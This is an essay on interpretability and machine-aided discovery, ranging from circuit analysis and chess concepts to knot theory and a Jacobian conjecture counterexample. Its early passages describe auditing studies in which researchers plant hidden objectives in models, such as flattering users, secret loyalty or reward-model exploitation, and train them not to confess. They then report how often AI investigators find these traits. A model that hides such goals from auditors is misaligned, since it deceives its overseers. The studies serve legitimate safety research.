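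*Pando* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which researchers train a language model to follow a rule. The rule checks some of a case's ten named fields in turn, then gives a yes or no. An AI agent sees the model's answers to ten random cases and has to predict how the model will answer new ones, with or without readings from interpretability tools. Because the researchers know which fields the rule checks, they can also test whether a tool points to those fields or to others that merely stand out.

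In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden trait, and another group tries to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would reward, including things they rewarded by mistake. Four teams who didn't know this investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth was the only team without access to the weights and training data. The result is encouraging, but the successful teams could search the training data as well as the internals, so we can't tell how much they would have found from the internals alone.

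One model is also too few for general conclusions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described the model behaving that way. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged at least one guess to be right.

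The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or changed the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference for models trained on conversations. One tool, which pushed a model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

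These scores measure the agent as well as its tools. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the agent used them too little, couldn't pick out the useful parts or failed to draw the right conclusion. A more capable investigator might have done better with the same evidence.

The planted behaviours can also be unreliable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on 13 of the AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than a model without the planted behaviour. Only seven passed. If an investigator finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the model doesn't reliably show the behaviour, rather than a mistake by the investigator.

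Results also depend on what the researchers plant. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an audit of 163 models with biases planted in a medical setting. All three tools that used the models' internals helped the auditor find racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether success at finding planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. Researchers plant them with brief, narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. So a score of 58% doesn't mean an auditor would catch 58% of the problems in a model that people use.

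### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

Each of these games has one right answer, but several explanations of an ordinary network may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for all such explanations of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one statement is true and then that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, then whether the second is true without the first. Both methods always give the same result, so one has to look inside a network to find out which it uses.

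The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers first listed every part of it that could do the task on its own, and found 85 such circuits. For each circuit, they then listed every consistent way of reading its neurons as logical operations. They found 45,543 readings in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could correspond to the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons and checked whether the algorithm and the network still gave the same output as each other. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

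The number of explanations grew quickly with network size, and no network had exactly one. With the first approach, the median was 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 for those with five.

However, the count includes the same algorithm in different places, so the network didn't have 45,543 rival explanations. "Exclusive or" also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amounts of noise that the researchers added, so few explanations can be ruled out. An explanation of a network that adds modulo 113 has to fit 12,769 pairs of numbers. The number of explanations fell when the researchers trained one network to do up to four logical operations at once. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models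 should show why it would.

It would help to also require that the network fail when a circuit is removed. The 85 circuits only had to work with the rest of the network removed. The circuit that OpenAI's researchers found for closing quotation marks passed both tests, which rules out a spare circuit elsewhere in the model that could have taken over. The researchers could still have misinterpreted individual neurons in the circuit.

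### Finding meaning in random numbers

Researchers can also check whether their tools seem to reveal meaning where there is none. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activity into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time. An AI model then writes a label for each feature, and researchers score the label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied this method to language models whose weights they had set at random, so the models had learned nothing. The labels scored about as well as those for trained models.

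The text that goes into a network has patterns of its own, so even a network with random weights reacts differently to "Tuesday" and "cat", and a tool can find a feature for each. A sensible label for a feature may therefore describe the text rather than anything the network has learned. Explanations of image classifiers have a similar problem. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods for highlighting the important parts of a picture gave much the same highlights after the researchers scrambled the network's weights.

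The explanation of modular addition does better on this kind of check. Nanda and colleagues followed their network from its random starting weights and found that it didn't use the five frequencies while it was memorising answers. The finding about how Claude adds 6 and 9 doesn't depend on a label alone either, because Anthropic's researchers also tested it by replacing the feature.

### What a good explanation has to do

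The American philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes explanations of how a mechanism could work from explanations of how it actually works. Each working model of the Antikythera mechanism's planetary gears is an explanation of the first type, and so were most of the readings that Méloux and colleagues found. To decide whether a part belongs to a mechanism, Craver suggests changing the part to see whether the behaviour changes, and changing the behaviour to see whether the part changes. Jonas and Kording's results suggest that such tests are only a first step, since they found many transistors that the games needed but still couldn't say what any of them did.

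Another American philosopher, James Woodward, holds that an explanation should let us work out what would have happened if things had been different. The pizza formula is better by his standard than the clock formula for the networks with fixed attention. Both formulas pick the same answers, but the pizza formula also predicts that the network will have less confidence in its answer when the two numbers are far apart on the circle.

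People can also explain a system at different levels. The neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Researchers have always agreed on what problem the addition networks solve, but they have disagreed about the procedure and the parts. McCracken and colleagues settled some of these disagreements by describing the procedure more abstractly. A vague enough description would fit any network, but theirs makes a testable prediction that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of *p*. The prediction held for the wide range of values they tested.

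If two explanations are equally good by all these standards, it may not matter which one we choose. Méloux and colleagues discuss this reply to their findings. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that whether an explanation is good depends on what someone wants to know. An engineer who wants to fix a fault may need only an explanation that predicts what a change will do.

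The reply is less helpful to someone who wants to know which algorithm a network really uses. Researchers can intervene wherever they like in a network, but when Méloux and colleagues did so, both of their candidate algorithms still passed. A further experiment might separate the two, or the network might contain both. There may also be no fact of the matter, as Dennett thought was sometimes true of what an artefact is for.

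An incomplete explanation can still show things that a network's answers don't. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they went back through the training and measured how well the network could do with those frequencies alone. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the examples, the network's performance on new pairs hardly changed, but the circuit for adding was gradually forming inside it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses this as an example of how interpretability can explain how networks learn as well as what they compute. However, the researchers needed the finished network to identify the frequencies, and they couldn't have predicted when its performance would improve.

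A good explanation can also give people a reason to rely on a model in cases that nobody has tested. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Researchers found that it uses the same machinery to add ordinary numbers, to find the month six months after August and to find the day five days after Wednesday. If it had only memorised a list of sums, we could infer little from its success on some of them about how it would do on the rest. A general method for adding should work on new sums too, provided that the model continues to use it. But the model might handle a differently worded question in another way, and researchers would have to look inside again to find out.

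## Can the inside of a machine teach people something new about the world?

The researchers who worked out how small networks add numbers on a circle learned a lot about those networks, but nothing new about addition. People hope to learn about the world from a network trained on data about something they don't understand, such as a disease. If the network predicts the disease well, it may have picked up a pattern that doctors have missed, and someone who looks inside might find it.

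But knowing how a model works is different from knowing about the thing it models. A doctor could follow every step of a network's calculation from blood test to risk score and still not know what causes the disease. It is less clear whether she could learn about the disease from a network she can't follow.

### Coins on a checkerboard

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can learn about the world from a model. She begins with one simple enough to run by hand. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, wanted to know why so many neighbourhoods are racially segregated. He put two types of coin on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other type, he moved it to the nearest empty square. He repeated this until no coin had to move. The coins ended up in separate clusters, even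 though a coin could stay where it was if only 30% of its neighbours were of its own type.

Anyone can understand Schelling's model completely, but it shows only that mild preferences could segregate a city. Real cities might be segregated because of racist institutions instead. Many years later, researchers tested his idea on real populations and found limited evidence for it. Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to explain.

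Sullivan thinks the same problem matters most with neural networks. One of her examples, Deep Patient, used medical records to predict illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes more accurately than rival models, though nobody could follow its calculations. If it had relied on which clinic a patient attended, a complete map of its neurons would have taught doctors nothing about schizophrenia. In later work she says that people need to know which high-level features a model relies on, but not the details of how it works.

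Critics reply that this is true only of a weak kind of understanding, and that anyone who wants to explain an illness with a network has to understand the network too. They have a point, because Schelling wrote his rule and knew what to test, whereas people are trying to find the rule inside a network. But the two sides agree on more than they seem to, since people usually have to study the network to find even Sullivan's high-level features.

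Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, extends the comparison with Schelling's board to scientific machine learning in general. Jensen (2026) objects to the comparison in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*. Schelling made up his rule, but a network learns its patterns from data, so they have some support from the start. Jensen thinks people lack knowledge of the causes behind those patterns. For example, a network might learn that people with yellow fingers often get lung cancer. Smoking causes both, so washing off the stains wouldn't reduce the risk of cancer.

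### Wolves in the snow

Researchers often explain a network's decision by building a second, much simpler model of it. A popular method called LIME makes small changes to an input, records how the network's answer changes and fits a simple formula to the results. For a rejected loan application, the formula might give a lot of weight to income and none to age. The network doesn't use this formula, and for a very different applicant the two may give different answers. Critics therefore say such explanations are only rationalisations, and one group has called their advantages "fool's gold".

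Fleisher (2022) answers in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that scientists routinely use false models. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, treats a gas as if its molecules didn't attract one another. They do, but under ordinary conditions the attraction has so little effect that the law is nearly right, and leaving the attraction out shows students that they can ignore it. Similarly, LIME can grey out everything in a photograph except a cat's face to show that the rest had little effect on the network's answer.

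The comparison to the gas law is good, but physicists know when that law fails and have a better equation for those cases. Fleisher acknowledges that different explanation methods often identify different features as important to the same decision. He shows that a simplified explanation can be good, but people still have to test each explanation they use.

*Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) also points out that the gas law describes gases, while LIME's formula describes another model. LIME's inventors deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. LIME correctly showed that the classifier relied on the snow, but snow is not part of what makes an animal a wolf.

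Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that these explanations are still useful in science if people treat them as a source of hypotheses. Researchers can then test whether a feature that an explanation highlights matters in the world. Oh points out that people learn from human experts even though experts' accounts of their own decisions are often reconstructions too. If this is right, an explanation can be valuable without being faithful to the network. A slightly wrong one might lead to a true hypothesis, just as a perfectly accurate one might lead to the idea about snow. But an unfaithful explanation is a poor guide to what the network has learned, and Oh excludes methods that do no better than chance.

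### Chess ideas that no one had taught

Chess is a good test case because people know the rules exactly and computers play far better than any human. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search procedure uses the network to explore many possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the network had developed many of the concepts human players use, although it was trained without any human games. Grandmasters already know those concepts, so Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for others in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

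The researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network. When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. One of the layers they studied produces 16,384. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in a layer's list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

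The researchers didn't know what they were looking for, so they used AlphaZero's own preferences. They took the continuation it liked best and a worse one that its search had considered, and looked for a direction *v* that gave the better one at least as high a score at every step:

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's activity for the preferred continuation and the worse one. Suppose each were only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) for the preferred continuation and (4, 3, 1) for the other. A direction that counts only the second number passes because it scores the preferred continuation higher, 5 to 3, while one that counts only the first fails because it scores it lower, 2 to 4. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many directions can pass a single comparison, so they added comparisons with other rejected continuations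 and chose the direction with the smallest total weight, which usually ignores most of the numbers.

The researchers tested whether each direction they had found represented a teachable concept by trying to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They looked for a version that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. Training on a concept's examples helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, even when the test positions were random. The examples therefore seem to have taught good chess in general as well as the particular concept.

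Next they removed concepts that looked familiar. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and recorded the patterns of activity each set produced. Then they tried to rebuild each concept by combining patterns from one set or the other. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the better match however many they combined. This removed another 27.1%. But the filter only compares games, and a grandmaster might know an idea well even if it rarely comes up in play.

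Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They first tried a set unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried a new set for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them. A puzzle counted as solved if they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
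|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move of bringing a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later it gave up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six. White stood better because the pawn's advance had exposed Black's king, and would have been losing without that pawn move. This grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying, and solved two of the four new ones afterwards.

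### What four grandmasters can show

The gain could be partly luck. Between them, the grandmasters studied 13 concepts. They improved on eight, got worse on two and stayed level on three. If studying made no difference, and each change was as likely to be up as down, there would be about a 5% chance of at least eight improvements among the ten changes. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. But that error seems too small. Thirteen whole-number changes that add up to 11, with eight gains and two losses, have a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still suggestive but much weaker evidence than the reported error implies.

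Even if the gain was real, the grandmasters may not have learned the particular concepts. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a player might simply start looking for strange moves. The researchers mention this possibility but think it less likely for players who already look for unusual ideas all the time. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated positions would have helped settle the question. The researchers made that comparison for their AI student but describe none for the grandmasters. They fairly call the human result a proof of concept.

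The study shows that a search through a network's internals can turn up chess ideas that the best human players miss but admire when they see them. The grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural". But nobody can say exactly what the concepts are. The researchers concede that it isn't clear what the positions for one concept have in common, and they warn that their descriptions may be incomplete. On Alison Hills's account of understanding, the grandmasters may have learned to handle new cases without being able to explain them.

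Sullivan's worry about the link to the world hardly applies to AlphaZero, which trained on real chess rather than a simplified picture of it. Anyone who doubts one of its plans can test it by playing out the position. The link is harder to establish for knots, proteins and planets.

### A formula for knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop, like a knotted piece of string with its ends glued together. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that stay the same however you bend the loop. One of these, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others come from the geometry of the space around the knot, which for many knots has a natural way of measuring lengths and volumes. Nobody knew of a connection between the signature and this geometry until Davies, Veličković and colleagues trained a network to look for one (*Advancing mathematics by guiding human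 intuition with AI*, 2021).

They illustrate the method with a well-known fact. For a solid such as a cube, the number of faces is the number of edges minus the number of corners plus two (for the cube, 12 − 8 + 2 = 6). Suppose someone who didn't know this trained a network to predict the number of faces from the edges, corners, volume and surface area. If the network succeeded, there would probably be a relationship to find. She could then change each input slightly and see how much the prediction changed, which should show that the volume and surface area don't matter.

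The knot network predicted the signature from a long list of geometric measurements much better than chance would allow. Its answers were most sensitive to three of them, and a second network that received only those three did almost as well. All three describe the surface of a tube around the knot. If you cut the tube once around and once along its length, it unrolls into a parallelogram, whose sides mathematicians write as the complex numbers μ and λ. By studying these numbers, the researchers came up with a new quantity, which measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle:

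slope = Re(λ/μ)

"Re" means the real part of a complex number. Half the slope turned out to be close to the signature. For example, one 12-crossing knot in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) has λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.28 + 0.51*i*. Half its slope of −18.6 is −9.3, and its signature is −8.

The researchers first conjectured that the error could grow only in proportion to the volume of the space around the knot, apart from a fixed allowance. With σ for the signature, this says that for some constants *c*₁ and *c*₂, every such knot satisfies

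|2σ − slope| < *c*₁ × volume + *c*₂

This is false, although it held for several large sets of knots. Counterexamples come from adding full twists to three strands of a suitable knot that run side by side in the same direction. Each twist changes the slope by about 9 but 2σ by only about 8, so the gap between them grows by about 1 each time. The volume stays below a fixed limit, so with enough twists the gap becomes too big for the claim to hold.

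The theorem they eventually proved has an extra term:

|2σ − slope| ≤ *c* × volume / *r*³

Here *r* is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop. Heavy twisting creates such a loop, so the theorem allows a larger error for the knots that disproved the first conjecture. There was a hint of this in the network too, since the injectivity radius was among the measurements it was next most sensitive to. Davies and colleagues also proved a version that doesn't need *r*, by adding a correction for each short loop that links the knot an odd number of times.

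The network showed the mathematicians where to look, but it never produced a formula for the slope. They had to invent the quantity, find the counterexamples and prove the theorem by constructing surfaces with the knot as their edge. Because the proof doesn't depend on the network, no link uncertainty remains, in Sullivan's terms, and the theorem would be true even if the network were wrong about every knot outside its training data.

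### Proteins and blood

Biologists can't prove their hypotheses this way, so they must compare what they find in a network with other evidence. In 2025 Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford University studied a network that had learned to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Many of the features they found with sparse autoencoders matched known biology, such as the places where proteins bind to other molecules. One feature responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern that occurs in a family of enzymes. It also responded to a protein whose entry in a major database didn't include the pattern, although the pattern was recorded in another database. The network had trained on sequences without these labels, so the second database was an independent check, but the record there also means that the pattern in this protein was already known.

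A finding that Goodfire reported in 2026 is closer to a discovery. The company studied a network that another firm, Prima Mente, had built to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, and found that it relied heavily on the fragments' lengths. If this holds up, doctors could measure the lengths without using the network. However, the way a clinic stores and processes blood can also affect the lengths. To show that the pattern is related to the disease, researchers would have to find it in patients from other clinics and compare them with healthy people whose samples were handled in the same way. Even then, they would still have to answer Jensen's question, because they wouldn't know why the disease changes the lengths.

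Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues that the standard of evidence should rise with the harm a mistake would do. She applies this both to outside tests of a model and to how much people need to know about its workings. An idea about a chess position needs much less support than a new test for dementia, because a mistake in chess would only lose somebody a game.

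### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his laws also worked for problems that Kepler's couldn't address. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's laws.

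They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving round a sun under Newton's laws, and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. It did this almost perfectly for solar systems it hadn't seen, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. Then they trained it a little further, on a new task of predicting the force on each planet. A network that had already worked out something like Newton's law should find this easy, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance:

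*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

To see what law the network was following, the researchers used software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which makes no physical sense. The software found the correct law every time when the researchers ran it on the predictions of a simpler model that they had given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the software wasn't the problem.

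This is a demanding test, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network may have had little chance to learn it. But that doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance. In a broader test, the researchers trained the network on 100 other simple quantities that depend on the masses, positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states, and it often gave different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

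Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a collection of shortcuts instead of one general law. They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they had one of these networks reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board were the same as on the real one. The network had kept enough information to predict the next move, which was all its training had rewarded.

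In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues did better with another network. They built Newton's laws of motion into its design, trained it on orbits, and recovered his law of gravity from it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that the assumptions built into a transformer affect which picture of the world it learns. So a network can lead people to a law of nature, but in Lemos's case people had already supplied much of the physics.

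Someone who correctly described every step of the orbit network's calculation would have a true account of its shortcuts but would be no closer to understanding gravity. Neither the network's accurate predictions nor her faithful description would have revealed the problem. Similarly, the knot researchers' first conjecture agreed with all their data, and they found that it was false by building knots that the data didn't include.

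A finding about a model becomes a finding about the world when people can state it without mentioning the model and confirm it with evidence from outside the model. The slope of a knot meets both conditions. The length of DNA fragments meets the first, but only evidence from patients can show whether it meets the second. Chess players can test the plans behind AlphaZero's concepts over the board, but they can't yet say what the concepts are, so a grandmaster who has learned one can only teach it the way she learned it, by showing someone more positions.

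## What does working out why a machine's result holds add to the result?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's plans learned to use ideas that nobody could state. In July 2026, by contrast, a machine gave mathematicians an answer that fits on three lines and takes minutes to check, but at first nobody could explain why it worked.

On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture on X. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, a model the company had released in June. The conjecture goes back to a question the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Stephen Smale included the conjecture in his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the 21st century.

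### Three polynomials

A polynomial map uses polynomials to calculate the coordinates of one point from those of another. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) is reversible, because the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes it. The map that sends *x* to *x*² isn't reversible, because 3 and −3 both go to 9. A warning sign is that its derivative, 2*x*, is zero at *x* = 0, where the graph turns round.

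For maps with several coordinates, the warning comes from the Jacobian determinant, a single polynomial worked out from all the derivatives. Wherever it isn't zero, the map is reversible close to that point. Keller asked whether a polynomial map must be reversible as a whole, by another polynomial map, if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. With one coordinate the answer is yes, because a polynomial with a constant derivative is just a straight line. With two coordinates nobody knows. Alpöge's map shows that with three the answer is no. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

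*F*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*F*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*F*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

We can check by hand that two points go to the same place. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term with an *x* or a *y* in it disappears, so *F*₁ is −1/4 and the other two are 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. Then

*F*₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

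*F*₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

*F*₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), and so does (−1, 3/2, 13/2), so the map can't be reversed. Confirming by hand that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes longer, but computers did it almost at once. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that by the time he woke up the next morning there was already a formal proof, written so that a program, in this case Lean, can check every step. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result separately with another program, Isabelle. They also proved that adding extra coordinates, which the map leaves unchanged, gives a counterexample in every dimension above three.

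So there was no real doubt that the result was true. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that anyone could check the example, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

### 1,329 coincidences

Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains that the example looked like a miracle because it had to meet more than three times as many conditions as it had coefficients to choose. It consists of three polynomials in three variables, each of degree at most seven. Each polynomial has C(10, 3) = 120 coefficients, so there are 360 to choose. The polynomials' derivatives have degree at most six, and each term of the determinant is a product of three derivatives, so the determinant has degree at most 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has C(21, 3) = 1,330 coefficients. For the determinant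 to be constant, all of these except the constant term must be zero, which gives 1,329 conditions.

This slightly overstates the case, because the three polynomials have degrees 7, 6 and 4, which gives 679 conditions and 239 coefficients. Meeting all the conditions isn't rare in itself either. The map that sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*x* + *y*⁷, *y*, *z*) meets them trivially, but it is easy to reverse. People were surprised by a map that met every condition and still wasn't reversible. Tao thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find such a map.

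He called his post a "digestion", the mathematicians' word for turning a correct proof into one that people can understand and use. His version starts from multiplication.

### Choosing one factor of a cubic

Take a linear expression *L* = *as* + *bt* and a quadratic one, *Q* = *cs*² + *dst* + *et*². Their product is a cubic:

*LQ* = *ac* *s*³ + (*ad* + *bc*) *s*²*t* + (*ae* + *bd*) *st*² + *be* *t*³

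A typical cubic is the product of three different linear factors, and any of the three could have been *L*, with the other two making up *Q*. So someone who knows only the product can't tell which pair it came from. A less interesting reason is that doubling *L* and halving *Q* leaves the product unchanged.

Tao removes that second ambiguity with a quantity called the resultant:

Res(*L*, *Q*) = *a*²*e* − *abd* + *b*²*c*

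The resultant is zero exactly when *L* is a factor of *Q*. Doubling *L* and halving *Q* doubles the resultant, so requiring it to equal 1 leaves only one version of each pair. A typical cubic then comes from exactly three pairs.

Fixing the resultant also makes multiplication locally one-to-one, meaning that two different pairs can't have the same product if they are close enough together. Since *L* isn't a factor of *Q*, the root of *L* (the ratio of *s* to *t* that makes it zero) is different from both roots of *Q*. If we change the pair very slightly, all the roots move only slightly, so we can still tell which of the cubic's roots belongs to *L*.

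The conjecture is usually stated for complex numbers. There, if a polynomial map between spaces of the same dimension is one-to-one near every point, its Jacobian determinant is never zero. The determinant is itself a polynomial, and a complex polynomial that is never zero must be constant. This accounts for all 1,329 cancellations without anyone having to look at the coefficients.

However, the conjecture is about maps from ordinary space, and the pairs with resultant 1 form a curved four-dimensional space that isn't equivalent to it. So Tao takes a three-dimensional slice, keeping only the pairs whose product has 1 as the coefficient of *s*²*t*. The five numbers now satisfy two equations:

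*a*²*e* − *abd* + *b*²*c* = 1

*ad* + *bc* = 1

If *a* isn't zero, we can choose *b* and *c* freely, then divide by *a* to get *d* from the second equation and then *e* from the first. If *a* is zero, the equations become *b*²*c* = 1 and *bc* = 1, so *b* and *c* must both be 1, and *d* and *e* are free. So every value of *a* leaves exactly two free choices, as we would expect in ordinary three-dimensional space.

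It remains to find three coordinates that describe every pair without any division. Tao found some by working out how *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* behave when *a* is close to zero. In the letters of the original map, *a* is *x*, and

*b* = 1 + *xy*

*c* = 1 − (3/2)*xy* − (1/2)*x*²*z*

*e* = (1 + *xy*)²*z* + *y*²(4 + 3*xy*)

with a similar polynomial for *d*. Alpöge's three polynomials are now just coefficients of the cubic. *F*₁ is *be*, *F*₂ is twice *ae* + *bd*, and *F*₃ is twice *ac*.

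These formulas also explain the points in the hand calculation. All three go to (−1/4, 0, 0), which stands for the cubic *s*²*t* − (1/4)*t*³. It has the factors *t*, *s* − *t*/2 and *s* + *t*/2, and each point picks out a different one as *L*:

| Starting point | *L* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | *t* | (*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2) |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | *s* − *t*/2 | *t*(*s* + *t*/2) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −(*s* + *t*/2) | −*t*(*s* − *t*/2) |

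When the map is *x*², the two starting points for a target meet as the target approaches zero, and the derivative is zero where they meet. Alpöge's map avoids this. For the target (−1/40,000, 0, 0), two of the three starting points have *x* = 100 and *x* = −100. As the target approaches the origin, these two go to infinity, and only the third goes to the origin. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, calls this "a loophole the Jacobian hypothesis never excluded."

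### The part that Tao couldn't explain

Tao's argument still depends partly on luck. Apart from changes of variable, there are only three types of slice, and only one of them is equivalent to ordinary space. He could verify this with the calculation above, but wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this miracle". He also disclosed that he had used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations.

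He wasn't the first to explain the example. His post links to an earlier geometric account, and van Dobben de Bruyn (2026), in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, credits Andy Jiang with explaining it on 20 July, the day after Alpöge's announcement. Jiang also used AI to find his explanation, so AI contributed to the understanding as well as the answer.

Van Dobben de Bruyn, who says he used no AI, proved exactly which slices work. For each *L*, we have to exclude two sets of *Q*s: those that have *L* as a factor, and those whose product with *L* has no *s*²*t* term, because no rescaling can make that coefficient 1. If we treat multiples of the same *Q* as one point, the possible *Q*s form a plane and each excluded set is a line in it. Apart from a degenerate type of slice, which he rules out separately, what remains is ordinary three-dimensional space exactly when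 the two lines coincide for one *L* and no other. In Tao's slice that *L* is *t*, because both sets then consist of the *Q*s with *c* = 0.

Half of his proof is a counting argument. In a number system with *q* elements, ordinary three-dimensional space has *q*³ points. There are *q*³ + (*r* − 1)*q* remaining pairs, where *r* is the number of times the two lines coincide. The two counts must match, so *r* has to be 1. Proving that *r* = 1 is also enough takes more geometry. His theorem covers many other spaces, in any dimension, so the lucky step in Tao's post is now one case of a general rule.

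### What people did with the explanation

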